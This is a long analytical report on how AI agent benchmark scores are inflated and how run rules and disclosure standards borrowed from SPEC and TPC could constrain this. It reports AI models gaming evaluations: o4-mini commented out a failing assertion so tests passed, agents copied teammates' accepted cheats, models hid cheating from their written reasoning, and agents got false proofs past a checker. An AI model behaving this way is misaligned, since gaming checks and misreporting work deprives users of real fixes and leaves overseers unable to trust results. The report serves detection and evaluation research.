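| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

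These rates are minimums, because the tool may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from five runs, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, or 1% of that model's 498 tasks.

In one of those runs, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program when a condition that should be true is false. This one failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model instead turned the assertion into a comment, which the computer ignores. The code passed the tests, and the grader counted the bug as fixed. A programmer who accepted the change would still have the overlapping data but would no longer get a warning about it.

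Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle is solved, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzles, but they never guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores the original files before grading. The low rate of successful cheating is therefore partly due to good test design, and the same models could cheat successfully more often on a benchmark without such protection.

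In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That figure is not comparable with CAISI's 4.8%, because AISI counts actions that are out of scope for the task, while CAISI counts only successful solutions. When AISI asked the models afterwards about their actions, they called them wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

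### Agents that copy accepted cheats

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, and how an agent behaves when working alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once per round of work. The experiments used six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

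Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Agents were instructed not to cheat and, if they could not complete the task, to write "ABORT" and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions. In most of those experiments, the record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

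Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% cheated in the first round when they worked in teams, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced much of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, to the effect that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

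A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. In a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

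Agents often copied a cheat even after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, which probably explains why so many copied it. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

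The evidence on whether the habit of cheating lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But that was within a single conversation, and the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

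These rates don't measure what share of ordinary benchmark passes are false, because Vaid chose tasks that no agent could pass honestly. About 80% of the agents also ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that real benchmarks contain tests that reject correct work, though agents can't see those tests in advance.

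Something similar happened in a less controlled setting at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automated checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

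### What transcripts reveal

A transcript records the instructions an agent received, its comments and the commands it issued. o4-mini's repair received a passing score, but anyone who read the transcript could see that the model had disabled the assertion. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text, so people can't read them all closely.

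CAISI has AI models read the test transcripts first. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and having people discard the false alarms. The reviewers became more reliable when they were also given the intended solution, because they could then look for successes that took a different route. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models because each one occasionally makes mistakes.

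Transcripts also help to explain failures. An agent that refuses a hacking task, or whose tools break, gets the same zero as one that tries and lacks the skill. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which covers AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts, looks at refusals and tool faults for this reason. The reason for a failure matters most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

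Reading transcripts can also reveal differences in how evaluators run the same test. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had let agents go online. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have internet access.

Automated detection needs checking too. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the submissions that a detection program flagged were not cheats, although a revised version was wrong less than 1% of the time. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so reviewers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Contamination is even harder to spot, because a model that has memorized a fix from its training data can type it in. If GPT-5.2's reasoning had not mentioned Django's "edit_only" option, its transcript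 could have looked like honest work.

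## Run rules: the conditions under which a score counts

Even without a benchmark special, contaminated training data or an agent that cheats, a company can raise its score by running a test ten times and publishing the best result, allowing its own product more time than rival products had, or leaving out tasks that went badly. Run rules limit these choices by specifying how companies must set up, run and report a test, and a score doesn't count if the company breaks them.

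### How SPEC limits the tester

SPEC lets testers choose the computer, the compiler and the compiler's options, within limits. For the base score, a tester must use the same compiler and options for all of a suite's programs in a given programming language, except for options that a program needs in order to work. For the peak score, the tester may tune each program separately, and may even run a program on practice data first and then recompile it using measurements from that run.

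According to SPEC, the base score represents users who care about performance but would rather not spend time tuning individual programs. Testers must publish the base score and may omit the peak score, so a vendor can't advertise only its most heavily tuned result.

Testers must also run every program more than once. If they run it three times, SPEC's tools use the median time, and if they run it twice, the tools use the slower one. All the runs behind a published result must take place in one continuous session, which stops a tester from combining each program's best time from different days. The computer also may not carry information about a particular program from one run to the next, because an adaptive machine could in principle recognise the program and its input and print the answer from an earlier run.

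Chip designers also need to talk about processors that don't exist yet, so SPEC lets them publish estimated performance. They must put "est." or "estimated" next to every such number, not just in a footnote, so that buyers don't mistake a simulation for a measurement.

### How the TPC limits the tester

The TPC's rules are meant to keep vendors from measuring a database under conditions that no customer would accept. TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A, counts how many new orders a system processes per minute, reported as tpmC. At least 90% of those orders must get a response in under five seconds. Without a limit, a vendor could let thousands of orders queue up and process them efficiently in bulk while customers waited.

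In an example from the TPC's specification, a system handles 105.548 orders per minute with 100 simulated terminals, and 90% of responses take less than 4.8 seconds. With 110 terminals it handles 117.572, but the 90% mark rises to 5.2 seconds, which is over the five-second limit. Interpolating between the two tests would give about 111 orders per minute at five seconds, but the vendor must report 105 because the TPC accepts only measured figures and drops the decimals.

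The TPC requires the measurement to last at least two hours, and the system must be able to sustain the reported speed for eight hours without an operator's help. A vendor therefore can't write its records to a fast dedicated disk during the measured period if the system would have to switch to a slower shared one later in the day. Unlike SPEC, the TPC doesn't require a second run to show that the result is reproducible, but a two-hour measurement averages out many brief fluctuations.

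Anyone who quotes a TPC-C score in public must also give the system's three-year price divided by its tpmC, and the date when the whole system will be available to customers. A vendor can still buy a higher score with more hardware, but the required price makes this visible, as it did with the record TPC-A system.

### What ten runs can add to a score

Computers usually take about the same time to run a program each time. Agents' results vary much more between runs, because a model chooses its words partly at random and one early choice can change the steps that follow. Rules on repeated runs therefore matter more for agents than they did for processors.

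Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its score on one run has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about two percentage points. If its developer runs the benchmark ten times and publishes the best score, that score will be about three points too high on average. A rival that has an equally good agent but publishes its only run will look about three points worse on average. Three points is half of what the best models gained on SWE-bench Verified in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

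Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes scores vary less from run to run. If the agent instead always solves 300 of the tasks, never solves 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100, it still averages 70%. Only the results on those last 100 tasks change between runs, so the standard error falls to one point.

| What the developer publishes | Average effect if every task has a 70% chance | Average effect if only 100 tasks vary |
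|---|---|---|
| A single run | None | None |
| The best of ten runs | +3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| The median of three runs | None | None |
| The worse of two runs | −1.2 points | −0.6 points |

SPEC's two options therefore differ. The median of three runs is unbiased, while a tester who saves time by running only twice gets a slightly lower score. Neither option fully prevents cherry-picking, because a tester could repeat the whole procedure ten times and publish the best median. In the first example, that would still add about two points. SPEC also expects later testers to be able to reproduce a published result to within a small margin, which provides another defence.

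Developers can raise a score far more by choosing the best attempt at each task than by choosing the best run overall. If the agent gets two attempts at every task and passes if either succeeds, its score rises from 70% to 91% in the first example and to 75% in the second. This is a legitimate measurement if a customer could also make two attempts and tell which one worked, but it isn't comparable with a score from single attempts.

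### The free choices in an agent's score

An agent's developer has at least six such choices to make, and most benchmarks leave several of them open.

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Better tools and instructions help the same model solve more tasks |
| Attempts | More attempts per task, or more runs to choose from, raise the score |
| Token and time budget | A larger budget lets the agent finish long tasks and check its work |
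| Effort setting | The model spends more or less computation on reasoning |
| Excluded tasks | Leaving out tasks changes what the percentage refers to |
| Grader version | A new scoring definition can move every score at once |

The scaffold is usually the most important condition. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer that picks the scaffold after seeing the results can therefore gain several times as much as one that picks the best of ten runs.

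Excluding tasks can affect a score even when that isn't the purpose. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble, and Epoch AI uses 484. If a model solves 80% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. The true difference is probably much smaller, but a reader can't rule out a drop of nearly four points.

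A change of grader affects every model. Arena, the company that runs LMArena, also ranks agents by how reliably they use the command line. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new definition of that score, under which a session with no failed commands now counts in a model's favour. Many models moved in the ranking, although the models themselves had not changed. The TPC avoids this confusion by treating TPC-C results as comparable only if they follow the same revision of the rules.

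Scores can depend on conditions so mundane that few developers would think to report them, such as the computing resources for the agent's tools. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about a study by Anthropic, reports that these resources could shift scores by up to six points in extreme cases. If the test environment allows no memory beyond the guaranteed amount, a brief spike in memory use kills the agent's program, and the agent fails a task it might have solved. The study suggests a hard limit of about three times the guaranteed amount, which prevents most of these failures without inflating scores. It also advises readers to distrust gaps of less than three points between scores unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

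Developers' own scores can still be accurate when a test leaves them few choices. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, and needs no scaffold. Epoch AI compared scores that seven developers had published with its own measurements:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
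| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Six of the seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI measured, but across all seven the reported scores were only about one point higher on average, which chance could easily explain. Some gaps on this test are larger. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

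### Private variants on LMArena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million head-to-head contests on the LMArena site, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that developers could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names, see how each one scored, and release only their favourite, leaving the other scores unpublished. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten private versions, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Academic laboratories tested none.

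Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has entered several of its own models on LMArena, so they had a competitor's interest in the outcome. They disclosed this. In an experiment, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model that did well on different internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

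Arena disputed much of the study. It correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is no surprise. But even with overlapping margins, a developer that can withdraw one of the two scores will withdraw the lower one and benefit from chance every time.

The dispute is about how much luck can raise a score. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. In their summary, testing ten versions gains about 100 points, but in their detailed description, testing 20 gains about 50. Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

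Arena's figure is plausible. If a model wins about half its contests, its rating after 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. A model rated 11 points above another is expected to win only about 51.6% of their contests, so luck alone can't turn a mediocre model into a leading one. It can still move a model past several close competitors, as shown by the four models ranked between the two identical copies.

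Developers usually enter versions with real differences, though, rather than 50 identical models, and choose the one that voters like best. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixed up gains from chance with gains from real differences. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Whether that is right depends on whether the version voters prefer is also better for other users or only has a style that suits the site. In either case, collecting more votes would not remove the gain from choosing it, because the gain comes from a real difference between the versions.

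Private testing also gives developers data. With one version on the site, Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts, and with three it collected 19.4%. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of it. When the data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result is no evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. That claim is too strong, since the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's ranking and the one based on human votes. But a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that training on this data would improve a model's results equally on both.

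Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version permanently and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's policy since April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither rule. Developers can still test multiple unreleased versions, see the results privately, and withdraw versions. But a score that includes votes from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and once Arena has begun testing a public model, it won't stop the test or withhold the score.

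New votes remove most of the benefit of luck, just as an eleventh run would show how much luck contributed to the best of ten. But readers still can't learn from them how many versions the developer tried. Willison made a similar complaint about Arena's first reply, which stressed that the site publishes only released models' scores. He thought the reply missed the point because the unpublished scores would help the public judge how well each company was doing.

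### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI created from unpublished mathematics problems that can take researchers hours or days. Earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch ran its own test after o3's release and published the result on 18 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the score was about 10%.

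Luck can't account for this gap. Even with only 200 problems, a score of 25% would have a standard error of about three points. There are at least three other explanations:

- **A different model.** OpenAI had tested a version from before the release. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, who said that the company had since optimised o3 to be cheaper to run and more useful in general.
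- **Different problems.** Epoch had changed the set of problems between the two tests.
- **Different conditions.** OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computation per problem.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 15 points each of these explains. A similar gap for the smaller o3-mini gives the third some support. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's test, which used a programming tool, and 11% with Epoch's scaffold. Epoch suggested a stronger scaffold, more computation or the difference in problems as possible reasons, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

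Some people also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to 50 questions held back for checking. OpenAI could therefore have trained on the test, but having access isn't evidence that it did. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version would probably have scored well above 10%, unless later changes to the model had undone the effect.

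Under SPEC's rules, OpenAI could not have presented the December score as an ordinary result. SPEC requires the tested components to be available to customers within a certain time, and allows figures from prototype methods only if they are marked as estimates. OpenAI could have used a label such as "25% est." to warn readers not to expect the same score from the product. This would have done the company little harm, since it was presenting a research result and the model wasn't yet on sale.

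Neither score is comparable with current ones, because Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### Common rules so far

Epoch's own tests come close to having run rules. Epoch publishes the instructions given to every model, the code for running most of its benchmarks and the number of runs. On FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run programs of up to 30 seconds each and use at most a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At 660,000 tokens it must submit an answer. Models in these tests therefore get the same tools and budget. But the rules bind only Epoch, so a developer can test its model on the same kind of problems with ten times the budget and call the result a FrontierMath score.

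Arena has more power to enforce its policy, because developers need the site to get a ranking. The site lists only models that the public can use. If a company gets a score for a model before release and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. The TPC had similar power over database vendors, who could not call a figure a TPC result unless it met the council's conditions.

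The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, has drafted AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. The guidance can give testers a common checklist, but a company can ignore it and still publish its score.

Even a complete set of rules would leave some differences. Many evaluators use a model through an outside company that hosts it, and Epoch found that scores for the same open model varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short. One ignored the effort setting, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort, and a rule requiring high effort would have had no effect.

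### Base and peak scores for agents

The main objection to fixed conditions is that they can understate what a well-equipped agent can do. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench, the customer-service test, through the company's own interface than through the standard one many evaluators use. An evaluator who required the standard interface for fairness would have measured the interface as much as the model. Equal budgets cause similar problems, so Claude Fable 5 got a larger one on the Remote Labor Index.

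Epoch says the right conditions depend on the question. A standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but a tester who wants to know the limits of current AI should use leading products such as Claude Code. SPEC's base and peak scores let a tester answer both questions in one report, and MLPerf, a benchmark for machine-learning systems, similarly divides entries into closed and open.

SPEC's base rules let Intel and AMD use different compilers, but each tester must use one set of options for all the programs in a language, so nobody can tune for each program separately. An equivalent rule for agents would let Anthropic use Claude Code and OpenAI use Codex CLI, but each company would have to keep the same scaffold, effort setting and budget rules for every coding benchmark in its table. It would also have to run every task, allow one attempt at each, and report the average over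 a number of runs fixed in advance. For a peak score, it could use a special scaffold for each benchmark and as many attempts as it liked, as long as it described them.

This version of base would prevent a developer from choosing a new scaffold for each test, but not from choosing an expensive one for all of them. The TPC's price rule would help with that. Suppose that two agents work on the same 100 tasks, with these invented results:

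| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 66 |
| Total cost | $200 | $900 |
| Cost per solved task | $3.33 | $13.64 |

Agent B scores 66% to Agent A's 60%, but each of its six additional solutions costs about $117. A company that needs those six might pay for them, while one with thousands of routine tasks would choose Agent A. Neither could decide from the scores alone. Prices for AI models also change quickly, so a developer would have to report the date and token count as well as the cost in dollars.

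SPEC can leave the peak score optional because vendors want to publish their highest scores. But an AI company that cites a low score as evidence of safety could publish only the base score and truthfully report that the agent failed under standard conditions. Safety claims would have to require the peak score, since people who want to misuse an agent won't limit themselves to the standard scaffold.

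## Full disclosure: what a tester must publish

A full disclosure report is the published record of configuration, settings and measurements that must accompany a score. Without it, a customer or rival can't tell whether the tester followed the run rules. The TPC does not accept a TPC-C result without one, and says a customer with the right products and documentation should be able to use the report to replicate the result.

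### Tandem's workbook of 1987

Full disclosure goes back to Jim Gray's DebitCredit test at Tandem. The 23 chapters of Tandem's *NonStop SQL Benchmark Workbook* (1987) include the auditor's report, the system's price, results at several loads, and listings of the programs, including the one that simulated the cash machines.

Tandem also published the auditor's criticisms. Tom Sawyer, of the Codd and Date Consulting Group, listed three "deficiencies":

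- Tandem simulated a tenth of the required terminals and had each one send transactions ten times as often, so the system needed less memory.
- It allowed two seconds for 90% of responses, when DebitCredit required 95% within one second.
- It had not installed enough disks to hold 90 days of history.

Sawyer also noted where Tandem had made the test harder than necessary, for example by writing all data to two disks and counting transmission time in the response time.

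The whole workbook is more informative than Sawyer's one-page letter. The letter lists linear performance among the points he verified, which would mean that doubling the processors doubles the speed. But his full report puts the 32-processor system at 208 transactions per second, about 10% below the 232 that a linear increase would give. The 208 was also interpolated between measured runs, a practice the TPC-C rules later forbade.

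### A TPC-C report from August 2026

A recent example is TTA's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2026), which runs to 47 pages. TTA, the Telecommunications Technology Association of South Korea, sponsored a test of Sunjesoft's Goldilocks database on a Taejin T&S server. Both vendors helped engineer the test. The system handled 101,552 new orders per minute (tpmC).

Clause 8 of the TPC-C specification sets out what a full disclosure report must contain. It also fixes the order of the sections so that readers can easily compare reports.

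| Part of the report | What TTA published | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The processors, memory, disks and network, and where the data sits | See that Goldilocks is an in-memory database on a server with a terabyte of memory |
| Code | A list of the program files, with the code in a separate appendix | Check that each transaction does all the required work |
| Settings | Values for the database, operating system and web server | Copy the useful ones, and look for any that weaken data protection |
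| Measurements | Response times, transaction counts, graphs and timestamps | Recalculate the score |
| Prices | An itemised list with discounts, and the suppliers' quotations | Try to buy the system at that price |
| Auditor's letter | An opinion and 14 points that received special attention | See what the auditor checked, and ask about anything missing |

The score is easy to recalculate. The system completed 42,653,886 new orders between 21:03:56 on 18 June and 04:03:57 the next morning. That is 25,201 seconds, so the system averaged 101,552.8 orders per minute. The TPC drops the decimals, which makes the score 101,552.

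A rival could also find something to challenge in the same measurements. The TPC's audit checklist requires the 90th-percentile response time for each type of transaction to be at least as long as the average. For new orders, TTA reports an average of 0.104 seconds and a 90th percentile of 0.103. These figures, as published, appear to fail the check, and the auditor doesn't mention it in the letter. A few very slow transactions or a difference in rounding could explain the discrepancy. It makes no difference to a buyer, because the limit is five seconds.

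The price list is more important to buyers. At list price, the system and three years of support would cost about 1.49 billion won. Discounts of 82% bring this down to 264 million won, or 2,605 won per tpmC instead of about 14,700. The TPC forbids individually negotiated discounts, so another customer should be able to get the same terms. The report gives an address for complaints from anyone who can't. A rival could check this by asking for a quotation. It could also try to order the second server, which TTA lists as available although Intel launched the server's processor in 2014.

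To test durability, engineers ran the system at full load and pulled out both of the database server's power cords. After the restart, they compared the number of orders in the database with the number the simulated users had completed, and looked up the last 500. TTA states that no committed order was missing, but it doesn't print the two counts, so readers have to trust the auditor on this point.

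*Cheaters Never Win, Even in TPC Benchmarks*, a column in the database trade magazine DBTA, jokingly calls vendors' special settings "cheating" and praises the TPC for making them public, because customers can learn from them. Its example is a vendor that turns off recovery features to gain another 0.5% or 1%. That is a poor example for TPC-C, since a database without recovery would fail the power test. But customers can still learn from the published settings, because vendors often document them poorly elsewhere.

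TTA's report has two gaps that would matter more for AI agents. None of the listed files is labelled as the program that simulated the 80,000 users and timed the responses, which TTA describes only as "internally developed". Tandem had printed its simulator in full, and the 1994 report *TPC Benchmark A Full Disclosure* also included the simulator's source code. Clause 8 also doesn't require testers to disclose how many earlier runs they discarded. This matters little for a database measured over seven hours, but reporting the best of ten runs can noticeably raise an agent's score.

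### SPEC's explanations and raw files

TTA's appendix gives the value of the setting "TRANSACTION_COMMIT_WRITE_MODE" without explaining what it does. SPEC requires an explanation for every tuning option and marks a result "invalid" if one is missing. The explanation must let a technical reader make a preliminary judgement about whether to use the option, and must disclose any effect on safety or accuracy.

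SPEC also requires parts that customers can obtain. The tester must identify them by names a customer would recognise, and they must come with documentation and an option for support. A product that has not shipped yet must become generally available within three months of the result's publication. The TPC has allowed longer. Oracle's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2013), dated 26 March, gives an availability date of 25 September.

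Testers are responsible for knowing their own setup. SPEC gives the example of a company whose installation script makes 351 changes to a computer, 34 of which nobody remembers. Seventeen of the changes affect performance, including four of the forgotten ones, and the tester must find and document all 17. The tester in the example decides that reinstalling the software from scratch would be easier. SPEC also makes testers run a program that inspects the computer, so the record doesn't depend entirely on what they write down.

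A vendor may advertise a SPEC score without first submitting it to SPEC. To keep vendors from using this to avoid disclosure, SPEC lets any member request the raw files, which contain the measurements and the configuration. The vendor must provide them to all interested members within 10 working days, and they become public as soon as it does. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000. A competitor requests the files, learns that the machine used 50 chips, and can then advertise its own score of 999 with 25 chips.

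This rule relies on competitors' self-interest. A competitor has the expertise to read a raw file and a reason to look for problems, while most customers have neither. Customers still benefit, because the competitor can publish what it finds.

### Why disclosure was not enough

The TPC already required vendors to publish their test data when Oracle used its discrete transactions option in TPC-A. Disclosure let outsiders see the option, but it didn't settle whether the option was legitimate or stop Oracle from advertising the results.

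A disclosure can also leave out an important feature, as xFusion's report did with Intel's Xalan optimisation. SPEC requires testers to update a publication if they later discover something relevant to performance, so an omission that nobody discovers stays uncorrected.

Long reports can also contain errors that nobody corrects. Oracle's 2013 report runs to more than 190 pages. Its price list adds up to $6,837,834 before a discount of $2,204,761, so the total should be $4,633,073, but the report gives $4,663,073. The $30,000 difference makes Oracle's system look slightly more expensive and doesn't change the rounded price of $0.55 per tpmC. The final pages describe a different network switch from the one in the price list and carry a 2010 copyright notice. This may not be a mistake, because the TPC allows testers to substitute switches in some circumstances, but the report's length makes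 it hard for a reader to tell.

### What AI companies publish about agents

AI developers disclose much less about most agent scores. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. These counts only show whether a developer published anything at all, which is a much lower standard than Clause 8. They also date from the end of 2025, and some developers have released long system cards since.

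*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers also changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Many of the questions concern training data, computing power and use after release, so the index is of little use for judging whether anyone could reproduce a particular agent score. But IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business.

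A developer can publish a lot and still leave out the conditions behind a score. Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages, but its results table for Claude Fable 5.2 omits most of these conditions for the Remote Labor Index score. TTA, by contrast, had to put its score, price, hardware and response times in a summary at the front of its report.

The most developed proposal for reporting AI test results is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and includes a three-page template. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a particular threat, give an example question, and describe the grading. They should also report which version of the model they tested,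 which safeguards were active, how they tried to bring out the model's best performance, and how much results varied between runs.

STREAM also covers how developers get from a score to a conclusion. A TPC report doesn't need this step because buyers want to know the database's speed itself, whereas a score on a biology test matters only because of what it implies about risk. STREAM therefore asks developers for human scores to compare with the model's, and for the results that would have changed their conclusion. That would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's threshold for biological risk. But STREAM is voluntary, and a developer could fill in every field of the template inaccurately.

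### A disclosure list for one agent score

A shorter list would cover most of the problems with agent scores described so far. A developer could publish it next to each score, with links to the longer files.

| Item | What the developer would publish | Where a missing detail caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version's identifier, effort setting, active safeguards and any fallback model | Meta's ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was not the one it released |
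| Scaffold code | The code, or the name and version of a product that customers can get | Changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15% |
| Prompts | All instructions to the model, including those in the scaffold | Epoch AI could not explain a ten-point gap on GPQA Diamond |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, money and computing resources for each task, and the amount used | Claude Fable 5 had three times the usual budget on the Remote Labor Index |
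| Number of runs | All complete runs and attempts per task, including unpublished ones | Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena |
| Exclusions | Every omitted task and the reason | OpenAI ran 477 of 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini |
| Grader | Its version, its instructions and how often it disagrees with people | An AI judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did |
| Transcripts | A record of every attempt, including failures | A grader passed o4-mini's repair although the model had only disabled a warning |

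Six of these items would fit on a page, and a developer needs most of the information anyway to run the test. The scaffold code and transcripts take more space but need little extra writing. Transcripts are the most useful for finding reward hacking, and they let a reader check some of the other items, such as which tools the agent had and whether it went online.

The number of runs is the hardest item to verify, because a developer can leave out bad runs. A benchmark's operator could keep the count if every run had to go through its servers. For benchmarks that anyone can download, readers would have to rely on the developer's word. Even so, misstating the number would be a clearer offence than omitting it is now.

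The list also has to stay with the score. If Anthropic copies another company's result into its own table, it should link to that company's disclosure or state that none exists. Readers would then know which comparisons between rows have a documented basis.

### Test answers, dangerous details and trade secrets

Publishing everything would damage some tests. A transcript from one of the Remote Labor Index's private projects would include the client's brief and a finished piece of work, which developers could train on. The problem is milder for public benchmarks because their tasks are already available, but transcripts of successful attempts would still give developers worked solutions.

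Developers could release such transcripts once the benchmark's operator retires the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that would have meant a wait of up to 18 months. In the meantime, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Readers could then check that the released transcripts were the originals. But buyers may have moved on to a newer model by the time the transcripts come out, so delayed release works better for catching misconduct than for informing a purchase.

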